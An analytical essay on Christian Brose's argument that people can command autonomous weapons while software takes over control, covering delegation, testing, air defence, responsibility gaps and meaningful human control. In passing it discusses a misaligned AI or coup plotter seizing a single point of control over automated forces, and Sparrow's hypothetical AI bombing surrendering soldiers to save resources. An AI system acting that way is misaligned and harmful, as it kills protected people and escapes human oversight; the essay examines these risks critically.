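# Christian Brose on human command and human control of autonomous weapons

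## What Brose means by command, control and autonomy

Christian Brose is an American defence executive and former Senate aide who argues that people can stay in command of lethal force while machines take over much of the sensing, planning and acting that an attack involves. Brose (2020) devotes a chapter of *The Kill Chain*, "Human Command, Machine Control", to this idea. He returned to it in May 2026 in a New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026). Armed forces usually speak of "command and control" as one thing. Brose's position depends on separating them, and on his own definition of a third term, autonomy.

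Early in his career, Brose wrote speeches for Secretaries of State Colin Powell and Condoleezza Rice. According to the author biography for his book *The Kill Chain*, he was a policy adviser to Senator John McCain from 2009 to 2015, then staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which McCain chaired, until 2018. Hammes (2021), in a review also titled *The Kill Chain*, adds that Brose oversaw four National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set US defence policy, in that role. He then joined the weapons maker Anduril Industries, and the Hoover Institution now lists him as Anduril's president and chief strategy officer.

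Anduril sells the kind of system that Brose defends. In March 2026 it raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'*. It is building an uncrewed combat aircraft, which Brose calls a robotic fighter jet, for the US Air Force. It also builds counter-drone interceptors and jammers. Its Lattice software connects such machines, turns sensor data into targets and assigns weapons to them. With a system like that, Brose told Douthat, "you are literally controlling acts of violence through software". The company also develops some weapons with its own money before the Pentagon has agreed to buy them, so a stricter rule on autonomy could directly cost it money. That is a reason to examine closely the several places where Brose speaks only in general terms.

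### The kill chain and the loop

Edgar Palomino, in American University's *Book Review*, lists the three steps of the kill chain in the book's title as understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, and taking action that creates an effect. Hammes reads the term more narrowly, as everything from locating an enemy target to killing it. Brose's own usage is closer to the wider reading, since he counts an Anduril jammer throwing an incoming drone off course as a completed kill chain, although nothing explodes and nobody dies. CNA (2021), an American defence research organisation, summarised a talk in which Brose tied the idea to deterrence, arguing that a country deters an opponent by convincing it that its capacity to sense, decide and act will fail, and that it therefore cannot reach its aims.

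Command is the authority to set an operation's aims and limits, along with the duty to answer for the results. Control is directing and monitoring the forces that carry out the commander's orders. A general exercises command by ordering a division to hold a river line and forbidding it to shell the town behind. Staff officers exercise control when they move battalions along the bank, track them and shift them when one is in trouble. "Human command, machine control" means that people keep command and software takes over a large part of control.

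An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, uses a similar definition and notes that such weapons have arguably been in service for decades. Its main example is Phalanx, a gun that many navies mount on their ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy says Phalanx can search for, detect, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them, by itself.

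Writers commonly sort weapons by the person's position relative to the "loop" of selecting a target and firing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists the usual three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine can act alone, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects targets and fires with no human input.

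Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to destroy a mobile missile launcher in a stretch of desert twenty kilometres across, before nightfall, and to hit nothing else. The drone finds a vehicle that its software classifies as the launcher. With a human in the loop, it sends the picture to an operator and fires only if the operator approves. With a human on the loop, it signals that it is about to fire and goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, it fires, and the operator learns of the strike afterwards. By the definition above, the drone is an autonomous weapon only in the second and third cases.

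The commander gives the same order in all three cases, specifying one kind of target, one area and one deadline. The cases differ in how people are involved in judging whether a particular vehicle is the launcher or a fuel lorry. In the first, a person makes that judgement. In the second, a person has a chance to correct it. In the third, people have made it only in advance and in general terms, when they designed and tested the software and when the commander set the limits. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* makes a similar distinction between control by design and the ability to terminate an engagement, which it treats as a last resort. Brose relies mostly on control by design.

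The second case can also turn into the third. If the enemy jams the radio link, an operator who was on the loop is out of it, whatever the rules are. Brose takes jamming seriously. He told Douthat that it is an advantage to have the pilot in the air near the robotic aircraft, where the pilot can stay in communication with them, and he called this a necessity for the ethical use of the technology.

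### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase is slightly older than Brose's book. It comes from *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA sponsored at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute. *Mosaic Warfare* proposed breaking up some of the US military's large, expensive units into many smaller, cheaper ones, which commanders could combine and recombine as a fight developed. In one example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels replace a group of three destroyers.

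Under the proposal, a human staff would struggle to keep track of so many pieces. In a war with heavy jamming, the person in charge may be a junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters and has no planning staff. Clark and colleagues' answer was "human command and machine control."

1. The commander works out an overall approach that follows the intent of his or her superiors, then enters the tasks through a computer interface, with an estimate of how large and how effective the enemy force is.
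2. The software identifies which friendly units are in communication and keeps their number to what one person can manage. From these the commander chooses the units to make available.
3. The software queries the available units. Each responds with data such as its distance from the operation and its relevant capabilities. In effect the units bid for the work, and Clark and colleagues compare the method to a ride-hailing app matching drivers to passengers.
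4. The software simulates possible operations and proposes one or more courses of action. Each sets out, for every task, the forces to use, their tactics and their movements.
5. The commander and staff check the proposals against their strategy and the guidance from above. If none will do, the commander changes the tasks and runs the software again.
6. Once the commander has chosen, the human staff sends out the orders, or in later versions the software does. Units carry on by themselves when communications fail. They report back when they finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the appearance of an unexpected enemy force.

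Most of this process is about assigning forces. In step five, a person chooses between plans. The plans include strikes because the software assembles kill chains from the available units, and an uncrewed unit may use machine learning to recognise its targets. No step requires or rules out a person approving each shot, so a military could run the whole process with a human in the loop on every weapon or on none. That choice is a matter of weapons policy, which in the United States is chiefly the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

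Clark and colleagues draw a limit at the top of the process. Software that determined the tasks, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan would be general AI, they write, unlike the narrow kind they have in mind. They are less strict at the bottom, where they count it as a benefit that commanders would spend less time working out how to attack specific targets, which often occupies them now. So the phrase, as its inventors used it, supports letting machines allocate forces under a plan that a person has approved. Using it to justify a weapon that picks its own target requires a further argument.

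It is also unclear how useful the commander's review is. Clark and colleagues tested a simplified version of the process in three wargames set around 2035, against an enemy whose moves followed a script. The players took to the software quickly and accepted most of its plans, tending to approve the forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the game version of the software, which had no proper simulation behind it and described the units very crudely. They also report that some players doubted unfamiliar combinations of forces and asked for explanations the software could not supply.

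I would not read much reassurance into this.

The games suggest that people will work with such a system. They provide little evidence of whether a commander would catch a bad plan, and the rules made catching one harder, since a player who rejected a proposal could only adjust the tasks and ask again, not write a replacement. Clark and colleagues also expect real commanders to scrutinise the software closely at first and accept its recommendations more readily as it builds a record. That may be sensible if the record is good, but it is also how people develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

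### Autonomy as delegation

Brose discussed his book with Bryan Clark, the first of the study's three authors, at the Hudson Institute on 19 May 2020, and Clark (2020), in *Transcript*, published the exchange in full. Brose credited the phrase to Clark and Dan Patt, and said that he had given it "pride of place" in the book because it captured what he already thought. (The transcript has him saying "human command and machine teaming", which is probably a slip, since Clark had used the right words a moment earlier.)

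The Pentagon's more common expression was "manned/unmanned teaming", which Brose dislikes because it puts the person and the machine on an equal footing. He sees the person as the superior and the machine as the subordinate. He also objects to an assumption he associates with such talk, that the machines are so new that existing law, policy and procedure for military operations no longer apply. Brose expects movement along a continuum. He told Clark that militaries will go on performing the same tasks, but who or what performs them will change.

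Brose said people talk about autonomous systems "as if there is such a thing", when autonomy really describes a relationship between a human who delegates a task and whoever, or whatever, receives it. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a drone is autonomous without asking which task someone has given it, within what limits, and on what evidence that it can do the job. A sergeant with orders to clear a building has autonomy in the same sense. For Brose, the evidence that a soldier or a machine can do the job comes from training and testing.

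Describing autonomy as delegation is helpful up to a point. It shows that a machine may have wide latitude in one task and none in another, and it keeps attention on the person who delegated the task. Step six of the CSBA process even includes an equivalent of a good subordinate reporting back when the situation changes. But the comparison assumes that a machine can take a subordinate's place, and a subordinate does more than perform tasks. A sergeant can see that an order makes no sense in the circumstances, or refuse an unlawful one, and a court can punish the sergeant for a crime. Calling the relationship delegation does not make any of this true of a drone.

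Brose gave Clark the mild example of the tens of thousands of people in the US military who process and distribute information from sensors, work that machines could do more of. He also said that today's "unmanned" aircraft need many people to support them, and that he wants to invert the ratio so that one person commands many systems. This would give the distinction between command and control practical importance. Someone commanding fifty aircraft cannot steer each one, so if the ratio is inverted, control has to pass to software.

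Brose does not use his terms strictly, however. In the same conversation he spoke of superiors "controlling" their subordinates, though in his slogan control is the machines' job. Six years later he told Douthat that Anduril's combat aircraft launch "entirely without human control" and fire weapons under human supervision, with one pilot perhaps leading three to five of them. Supervision might mean that the pilot can veto every missile, or only that the pilot monitors the aircraft in a general way. "A human being in command" fairly describes both arrangements, though in the terms of the desert strike they are different weapons.

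In the American University review of *The Kill Chain*, Palomino writes that Brose believes commanders can train, test and come to trust intelligent machines, whose decisions stay within parameters the commanders set. Palomino also finds him uneasy about "killer robots", and quotes him describing their use as "neither expected nor wanted". In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, Mitchell White, a former US Army officer, cites the "Human Command, Machine Control" chapter for Brose's claim that remote warfare can be more ethical than the current approach, but complains that Brose gives it only a few paragraphs.

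Other writers have since made a similar shift from control to command. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write directives for autonomous systems before deployment, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that the term replace "meaningful human control", the standard that many advocates of regulation want for attacks. The 2026 paper argues that a chain of human decisions always precedes the deployment of an autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Brose needs a similar claim, because a commander who sets the limits but never sees the target is in command only if giving the order makes the commander answerable for the strike.

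## Brose's argument for delegating lethal tasks to machines

Brose's case for letting machines do lethal work rests on three premises, which he has put forward in much the same form since 2020.

1. War consists of tasks, such as finding a missile launcher, tracking it and destroying it. Someone or something has to perform each one.
2. Commanders already delegate tasks to subordinates whom they do not watch. They set limits, they train and test people, and they allow more freedom to those who have earned their trust.
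3. Machines can earn trust by the same process.

Brose concludes from these points that one person can command many machines without directing each one. His argument also covers lethal tasks.

He explained the second premise most fully in ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*, an interview from the week of Beijing's September 2025 military parade. He said commanders set "the left and right limits" within which their forces make decisions, give some subordinates more freedom than others, and occasionally step in to control an outcome themselves. Brose called this delegation a "massive superpower" that the Chinese and Russian militaries lack, and said it was not crazy to apply the same framework to robots.

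The first premise treats war as a list of tasks, which makes firing at a vehicle look like the same sort of thing as sorting radar returns, only harder. Anyone who thinks that killing a person requires a human judgement about that person will deny that killing is a task like the rest. Brose has some sympathy with this objection. He told ChinaTalk that a human should decide whether an object is a legitimate military target, and should also make the decision to begin the violence. Beyond that, he thought most of the process could be automated. Neither exception follows from his premises, and he defended the one about targets by saying he was not sure "we're ready to hand that off to robots". That doubt is about whether machines have proved trustworthy yet, so it falls under the third premise.

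### Subordinates who can refuse

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, treats soldiers' ability to question, delay or refuse orders as a safeguard. An army works because each level breaks an order into smaller ones and passes them down, so that "take and hold this island" becomes a course for one ship and a target for another. If someone near the top is corrupt or an impostor, the army carries out their bad order in the same way. People lower down can stop it because they have some room for judgement, up to refusing an order that is manifestly unlawful.

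Torges's first example of losing the human capacity to refuse orders is the robotic wingman, such as Anduril's combat aircraft, which will not hesitate or refuse as a human pilot might. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and works out the individual attacks for a swarm. Militaries could in principle keep automating one layer after another until a single person commands a force that carries out any order. A hacker, an officer planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to capture only one point of control. Torges argues that the risk rises well before this extreme, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

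Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the political version of the argument. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and machines loyal to one person would remove that need.

Brose told ChinaTalk that Beijing may delegate more to robots because it distrusts armed people "who may have a mind of their own" and who might dislike the regime or decline to follow orders. He had said something similar in 2020. But robots would also free Washington from the risk that soldiers might refuse orders. It is also odd to praise American delegation as a superpower and then extend it to machines. Delegation works well in the US military partly because junior officers use their own judgement when the plan fails, and a machine that stays strictly within its limits can't do that.

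Brose's best reply would be, first, that giving a pilot four robotic wingmen replaces only four people who might have refused orders, in a force that still has hundreds of thousands. Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard. Soldiers have carried out many massacres under orders, and someone who wants to refuse may have only minutes to decide, with partial information, and may face a court martial if he is wrong. A military could design better safeguards. Torges borrows several from the control of nuclear weapons: cryptographic proof that an order is genuine, a limit on how much of the force any one position can command, and a rule that more than one party must agree to commit the force. Machines could even be designed to refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

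This reply saves the second premise, but only in an amended form. Every extra person who can stop an attack, though, offsets part of the reduction in personnel that Brose wants from having one person command many machines. Torges also expects commanders to welcome measures that protect their own control but resist those that check their orders. Brose rules out a check by the manufacturer. He told Douthat that working for the government is "kind of an all-or-nothing venture", and that a company which cannot accept this should walk away. The remaining checks are the courts, Congress and the voters, none of whom are present when an order is given.

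### What testing can show

In 2020 Brose said that militaries would come to trust intelligent machines by evaluating them as they do people, or the simpler machines they have relied on for years. There is some precedent for this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) points out that the US military long ago developed, tested and deployed munitions that complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them.

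How much trust a test can justify depends partly on the number of trials. Suppose a drone picks out the right vehicle in all of 300 trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 per cent. The trials are therefore decent evidence that the drone errs less than once in a hundred attempts. Showing the same for one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Both figures assume that the drone will work in conditions like those of the trials. A perfect record in a dry American desert is very little evidence of how the drone will perform in a rainy harbour where the enemy has painted lorries to look like launchers.

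We don't test a sergeant in every village, because we know enough about people in general to trust one in a new place. A sergeant who has never seen a particular school bus still knows what a school bus is. We have much weaker grounds for assuming that a machine-learning system will handle unfamiliar cases. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that current models are opaque, open to deliberate deception and fragile when conditions differ from their training, in ways that older rule-based weapons were not. ARI adds that this fragility is most dangerous where autonomy is most useful, such as in a fight with no communications, and that no human can step in there. ARI is not a neutral source, since it is campaigning for Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. But Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI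 Research and its Applications*, also count poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting.

Brose does not really dispute this. He told Douthat that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky" and need some retraining in a new environment. Anduril has about 330,000 acres of test sites, where it breaks its own products every day. He said that no company's equipment had worked on arrival in Ukraine, and that anything that did work stopped working within weeks or months. He argues that the military and its suppliers have to keep testing, retraining and rebuilding their systems, and that operators will not use a system that behaves unpredictably.

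This answer is convincing for a jammer. When a jammer fails and a drone gets through, everyone notices, and engineers can fix the fault that week. A targeting error may be much harder to notice. If a drone destroys a fuel lorry that it has classified as a launcher, its log will record a success, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless somebody visits the wreck. Operators also have a stronger reason to reject a weapon that endangers their own side than one that misjudges strangers far away.

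Constant rebuilding also makes it harder for a machine to earn trust. A sergeant can build up a record by remaining the same person, but retraining partly changes a drone's software, so old test results no longer fully apply. A military can repeat its tests after each update, but it will be tempted to test less in a war where the enemy adapts every few weeks. Brose's third premise therefore holds best for narrow tasks in stable conditions where errors are easy to see, and hunting targets in enemy territory is nearly the opposite of such a task.

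### Air defence and the higher bar for attack

Brose would probably accept that ranking. He insists that how much to delegate depends on context, and he treats defence and attack very differently.

Brose's argument is easiest to make for air defence, where the defender has to identify an incoming weapon, choose a response and carry it out within seconds, faster than people can. Anduril's approach, as he described it to Douthat, is to try jamming first and to fire interceptors only if that fails. This order makes sense for safety as well as cost, since jamming the wrong object will usually do less harm than blowing it up.

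Brose wants "a far higher bar" for an attacking machine that someone sends "downrange to go hunt targets" and that makes its own decisions about what to shoot. He argues that an attacker usually has more time, so a person can be involved without losing the battle. He also argues that the defensive machine is protecting human life, while the attacking one goes out to take it.

The reason about time is stronger than the one about purpose, because a strike on a launcher that is about to fire also protects life, and a defensive missile can kill the wrong people. Brose told ChinaTalk that in defence "the consequences of being wrong are much higher", meaning the loss of one's own forces or population. Here he considers only the error of failing to shoot, not that of shooting at a friend.

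The second error occurred twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. A British military inquiry into the first case found that the software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

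A person therefore made the final decision about the Tornado, but this did not save the aircraft. The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. In Brose's terms, people had set the limits too wide. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

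The case for automated air defence still stands. The board judged Patriot successful against the missiles, and a slower system might have led to more deaths than it prevented. But Patriot was a rule-based system that had been in service for nearly twenty years, and it still failed when the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft differed from what its designers had expected. If that can happen in Brose's easiest case, a hunting drone should be held to a very high standard.

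Brose does not say how high the bar should be. He gave Douthat no error rate, and he did not specify a type of test or an official who would decide. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph addressed to the US Department of War, argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and choose when and where to use them. That is true of careful and reckless uses alike, so it cannot set a bar. More usefully, Deveraux asks the department to define appropriate human judgement throughout an engagement.

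The standard for delegating lethal tasks may also change. Brose expects countries to delegate more wherever they see an advantage. When Douthat asked whether a long war would erode moral limits, as the world wars had, Brose replied that what people are willing to condone "is going to change based on the circumstances".

### Areas of active hostilities

His third case is offensive action within a declared area. When the United States goes to war, Brose told Douthat, it declares "areas of active hostilities", in effect telling fishing boats and airliners to stay out. Commanders lower the threshold for using force inside these areas and could delegate more to machines there. Because outsiders have been warned, he said, the military has "much higher assurance" that it will not kill civilians by mistake. He had told ChinaTalk that this was US military doctrine and "the law".

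The phrase "areas of active hostilities" comes from the Obama administration's 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes. Outside such areas, the guidance required near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians, while inside them the ordinary law of war and the military's own rules of engagement applied. In a December 2016 report, the White House explained that the phrase was a term of that policy, not a legal term of art. Brose is right that the threshold is lower inside these areas, but the designation is an internal decision about who may approve a strike and on what standard, and it does not warn anyone to leave. His example of the fishermen fits a different practice, the exclusion or warning zones that navies announce at sea.

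Neither kind of zone removes the legal protection of the people inside it. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a fisherman who missed or ignored the warning is still protected. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, a country does not escape its duties by declaring a zone.

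How much a declared zone helps therefore depends on who is left in it. Brose's argument is strong in open ocean with no commercial traffic, where nearly everything that moves may be a warship, but weak in a city, where the old, the sick and the stubborn stay behind. Even a zone with no civilians will contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control over a weapon by time, geography and discernment. A declared zone fixes the geography and can come with a time limit, but it doesn't help a machine recognise someone who is trying to surrender.

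### What changed between 2020 and 2026

In 2020 Brose talked mostly about handing machines the "lower, more technical, repetitive tasks", such as processing sensor data. People would set very clear parameters, and the machines would not go off and do things on their own. By September 2025 he was discussing the use of force directly, and he reserved two decisions for a human being. In May 2026 he told Douthat, "I absolutely can imagine a world where we build lethal autonomous weapons". He added that "we" would use them as Douthat had been describing. This is a little unclear, because Douthat had just asked about human approval becoming a rubber stamp. But Brose went straight on to discuss declared zones and delegating more operations to machines inside them, so he evidently meant real delegation.

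This differs from what he told ChinaTalk. A weapon that chooses what to shoot is deciding whether an object is a legitimate target, unless a human makes that decision by approving a whole class of objects in advance. Brose may well mean that, but he has not said so.

His principle, though, has always been that people may delegate whatever they have good reason to trust a subordinate to do, within limits they have set. It never excluded killing. He now openly applies it to a wider range of tasks, and the two human decisions of 2025 now look like a judgement about the technology of the day. That technology is changing, and Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss fully autonomous weapons that are already in testing.

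The phrase "neither expected nor wanted", which Palomino's American University review quotes from the book, suggests a sharper reversal. But the review omits the rest of the sentence, so the phrase could be a forecast, a regret or a description of how other people feel. Other readers did not conclude that he had rejected such weapons. *Observations*, a blog review by a member of the US Air Force, mentions only that he acknowledges philosophical resistance to them around the world. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) cites the book in support of a scenario in which autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war, and calls that assumption optimistic. The quotation is thus weak evidence that Brose once opposed lethal autonomous weapons in principle, though if he did mean that nobody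 should expect them, he has changed his mind.

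## Who is responsible when a machine carries out an attack

A commander has a duty before an attack to prevent wrongful harm, and may deserve blame afterward. An officer who sends out an untested drone fails in that duty even if the drone happens to hit the right vehicle. If an officer takes every reasonable precaution and the drone still kills a family, the officer may deserve no blame. A government can still compensate the family when no one was at fault.

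Both usually depend on knowledge and influence. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher S. Kate Devitt treats people as morally responsible only if they decided freely, understood the situation, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences and were able to act. The commander who sends a drone after the missile launcher in the desert meets most of these conditions before the launch. He knows the type of target, the area and the deadline, and he may know the drone's test record. He doesn't know which vehicle the drone will find, and he can't intervene if the enemy jams the radio link. Command therefore gives him a good deal of power to prevent predictable mistakes, but much less knowledge of any particular death or influence over it.

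### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that autonomous weapons would produce such gaps. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an AI does it.

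Sparrow starts with the programmers, who are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on that risk. And if the system learns from experience, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for them. Sparrow thinks this is fair as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But he argues that once a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it, and at some point it becomes unjust to blame the officer.

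The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would oblige us to make amends if it turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable weapon can suffer in that way. If one could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too immature to be blamed. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

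Sparrow's argument is weakest where it infers the officer's innocence from the machine's choice. He concedes that the sense in which an autonomous machine "could" do otherwise must remain "somewhat mysterious". There is no such mystery about a drone that destroys a fuel lorry because its software misclassified an image. Sparrow also says that existing weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument doesn't apply to most of what armies now use.

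Responsibility is a problem for Brose's comparison between machines and subordinates. When a sergeant commits a war crime, a court can convict both the sergeant and the commander who ordered the crime, or who knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. If a drone replaces the sergeant, nobody bears the sergeant's share of the responsibility, and that share grows as the machine becomes more like a trusted subordinate.

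### The commander who accepts the risk

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the commander is responsible for the decision to use them, even if he did not foresee a particular death. If he orders 1,000 drone attacks knowing that one in a hundred will hit the wrong target, he should expect about ten mistakes and cannot claim that they were unforeseeable. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he hoped to achieve and what else he could have done. Ten mistakes might be defensible if the aim was to stop a missile barrage on a city, but not if it was to clear a car park.

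Himmelreich (2019) defends a version of this view by explaining a commander's responsibility in terms of control. He limits one of his claims to cases in which the commander has a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon and only deployment risks harm. This limit is sensible because a commander may have little choice. If missiles are on the way and a lieutenant's superiors have given her only autonomous interceptors, she has much less choice than the people who equipped her unit, and they should bear more of the responsibility. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us" and denies that there is a robot decision to explain.

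The reply works well for risks that the commander knows about or ought to know about. It works less well when a drone fails in a way that no test revealed, because the commander accepted only the general risk that machines can fail. The testers are to blame if they were careless, but if nobody was, the death was an accident. Sparrow allows for accidents in war. He objects to weapons whose ordinary use makes it impossible to assign blame. How often that would happen depends partly on testing. A military that keeps retraining its drones in the field, as Brose expects, will have more failures of this kind than one whose tests are up to date.

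Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest closing the gap by agreement. A senior person would accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines did, in return for the prestige of the office. This would guarantee that someone could be held to account. It might also prevent some harm, since a general whose career depended on a drone would probably ask harder questions about it. But the agreement would not help the general predict an unforeseeable failure, and a general who agrees to take the blame for one does not necessarily deserve it.

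Not everyone would accept that last distinction. According to Oimann and Tollon (2024), the two sides of this debate often talk past each other because they have not stated their assumptions about what responsibility is. Some think blame is correct only if the person blamed is already responsible, and for them the general's promise is a legal fiction. Others think being responsible means being someone a fair practice would hold to account, and for them a well-designed promise might be enough.

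### Writing the orders in advance

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will act while nobody can intervene. It would give commanders more of the knowledge they need. Its counterpart in medicine, the advance care directive, records the treatment a patient would want if he could no longer decide.

The commander works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They slow down fast engagements until a person can follow each decision, and speed up long, dull patrols during which attention would wander. They then write a directive stating what the machine can and cannot do, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, and which functions the manufacturer is responsible for. The commander signs this directive. In the field, the machine compares its sensor data with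 the scenarios in the directive, acts within the limits and keeps a record for later review.

This account of command is much fuller than the one Brose has given, and it makes command harder to fake. Devitt holds that a commander who signed after receiving partial or misleading information did not decide freely, and so is not morally responsible for the decision. She argues that if the use of a weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification, but she does not endorse any particular weapon.

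Suppose the drone in the desert leaves with such a directive. It may destroy one type of launcher in one area before nightfall, and it may not attack near buildings or civilian vehicles. An hour later the launcher's crew arrange by radio to surrender to a nearby unit and start driving towards that unit's lines. Jamming has cut off the drone's communications. The drone finds the right type of vehicle in the right place, with no civilians nearby, and destroys it.

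Everyone followed the directive. The commander had not heard about the surrender and couldn't have recalled the drone even if he had. A pilot might have picked up the news on the radio, or wondered why a launcher was driving openly towards the enemy. The directive could have required the drone to hold its fire whenever something looked odd, but that would have helped only if the software could detect oddness. Devitt notes that people have likened making an AI aware of its own unreliability to a potentially intractable problem in cognitive science.

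The commander can still be blamed for sending out a weapon that nobody could recall for several hours. The directive makes that decision easy to find and examine, which is an advantage over a vague order. But the commander is responsible only for risking other people's lives. No one is responsible for the decision to kill these particular men, because no one made it.

Devitt cites extensive evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and the options are rarely simple. War is harder in one respect, because an enemy can study a directive and look for ways around it.

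### What meaningful human control adds

One remedy is to shrink the area and shorten the time in which the drone may act alone. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016), which coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", argues that when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change.

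Article 36 starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer says so, without any real awareness of the situation, is not in control either. From these it derives four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings
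- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard.

Brose would agree with much of this, since he also wants predictable machines, human-set limits and someone in charge. They differ mainly on how much a single human decision can cover. Article 36 reads the law of war as requiring a human legal judgement about each attack, on a specific military objective, in the circumstances at the time. An attack may involve several strikes, so a person need not approve every shot, but a machine may not start another attack without a new human judgement. Brose's idea of command doesn't rule out a single order covering a week of attacks.

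Brose and Article 36 also differ over what the person must know. Article 36 holds that the commander must understand what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets and what else is likely to be in the area. Brose asks that operators trust the system because it has performed well, which they could do without understanding it.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, leave the demand for intervention loose. They allow that another machine might intervene in very fast systems, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. But they insist that some identifiable person remain accountable. They also treat accountability as serving both purposes distinguished at the start of this section, locating blame afterwards and guiding people's conduct beforehand.

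The order to destroy one launcher before nightfall might therefore meet the standard, particularly if the radio link holds. An order to destroy every launcher that a drone finds in a province over the next week would not meet it, even though a human would be "in command" in Brose's sense.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that the person controlling a weapon should act as a fail-safe when it goes wrong, be someone who can be held accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. Like Brose, they treat air defences as less troubling than weapons that search for targets. They contrast Israel's Iron Dome with its Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. But Brose would let the government fighting the war decide how much human control to require, while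 Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level by default and allow exceptions only where states had agreed on them for specific weapons and uses.

### The human as a rubber stamp

Douthat asked Brose whether the military could keep a policy of having a human in the loop while the speed of the technology turned that human into a rubber stamp. He suggested that nobody wants to be "the midlevel soldier who says no" to the AI. Brose said this was also "highly contextual" and turned to the use of lethal autonomous weapons in declared war zones.

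On a generous reading, Brose meant that where people cannot keep up, a military should openly delegate decisions to machines in suitable settings instead of pretending that someone is checking. That would at least be honest. But he didn't say how many targets one person can properly judge, or what should happen to a soldier who keeps rejecting them.

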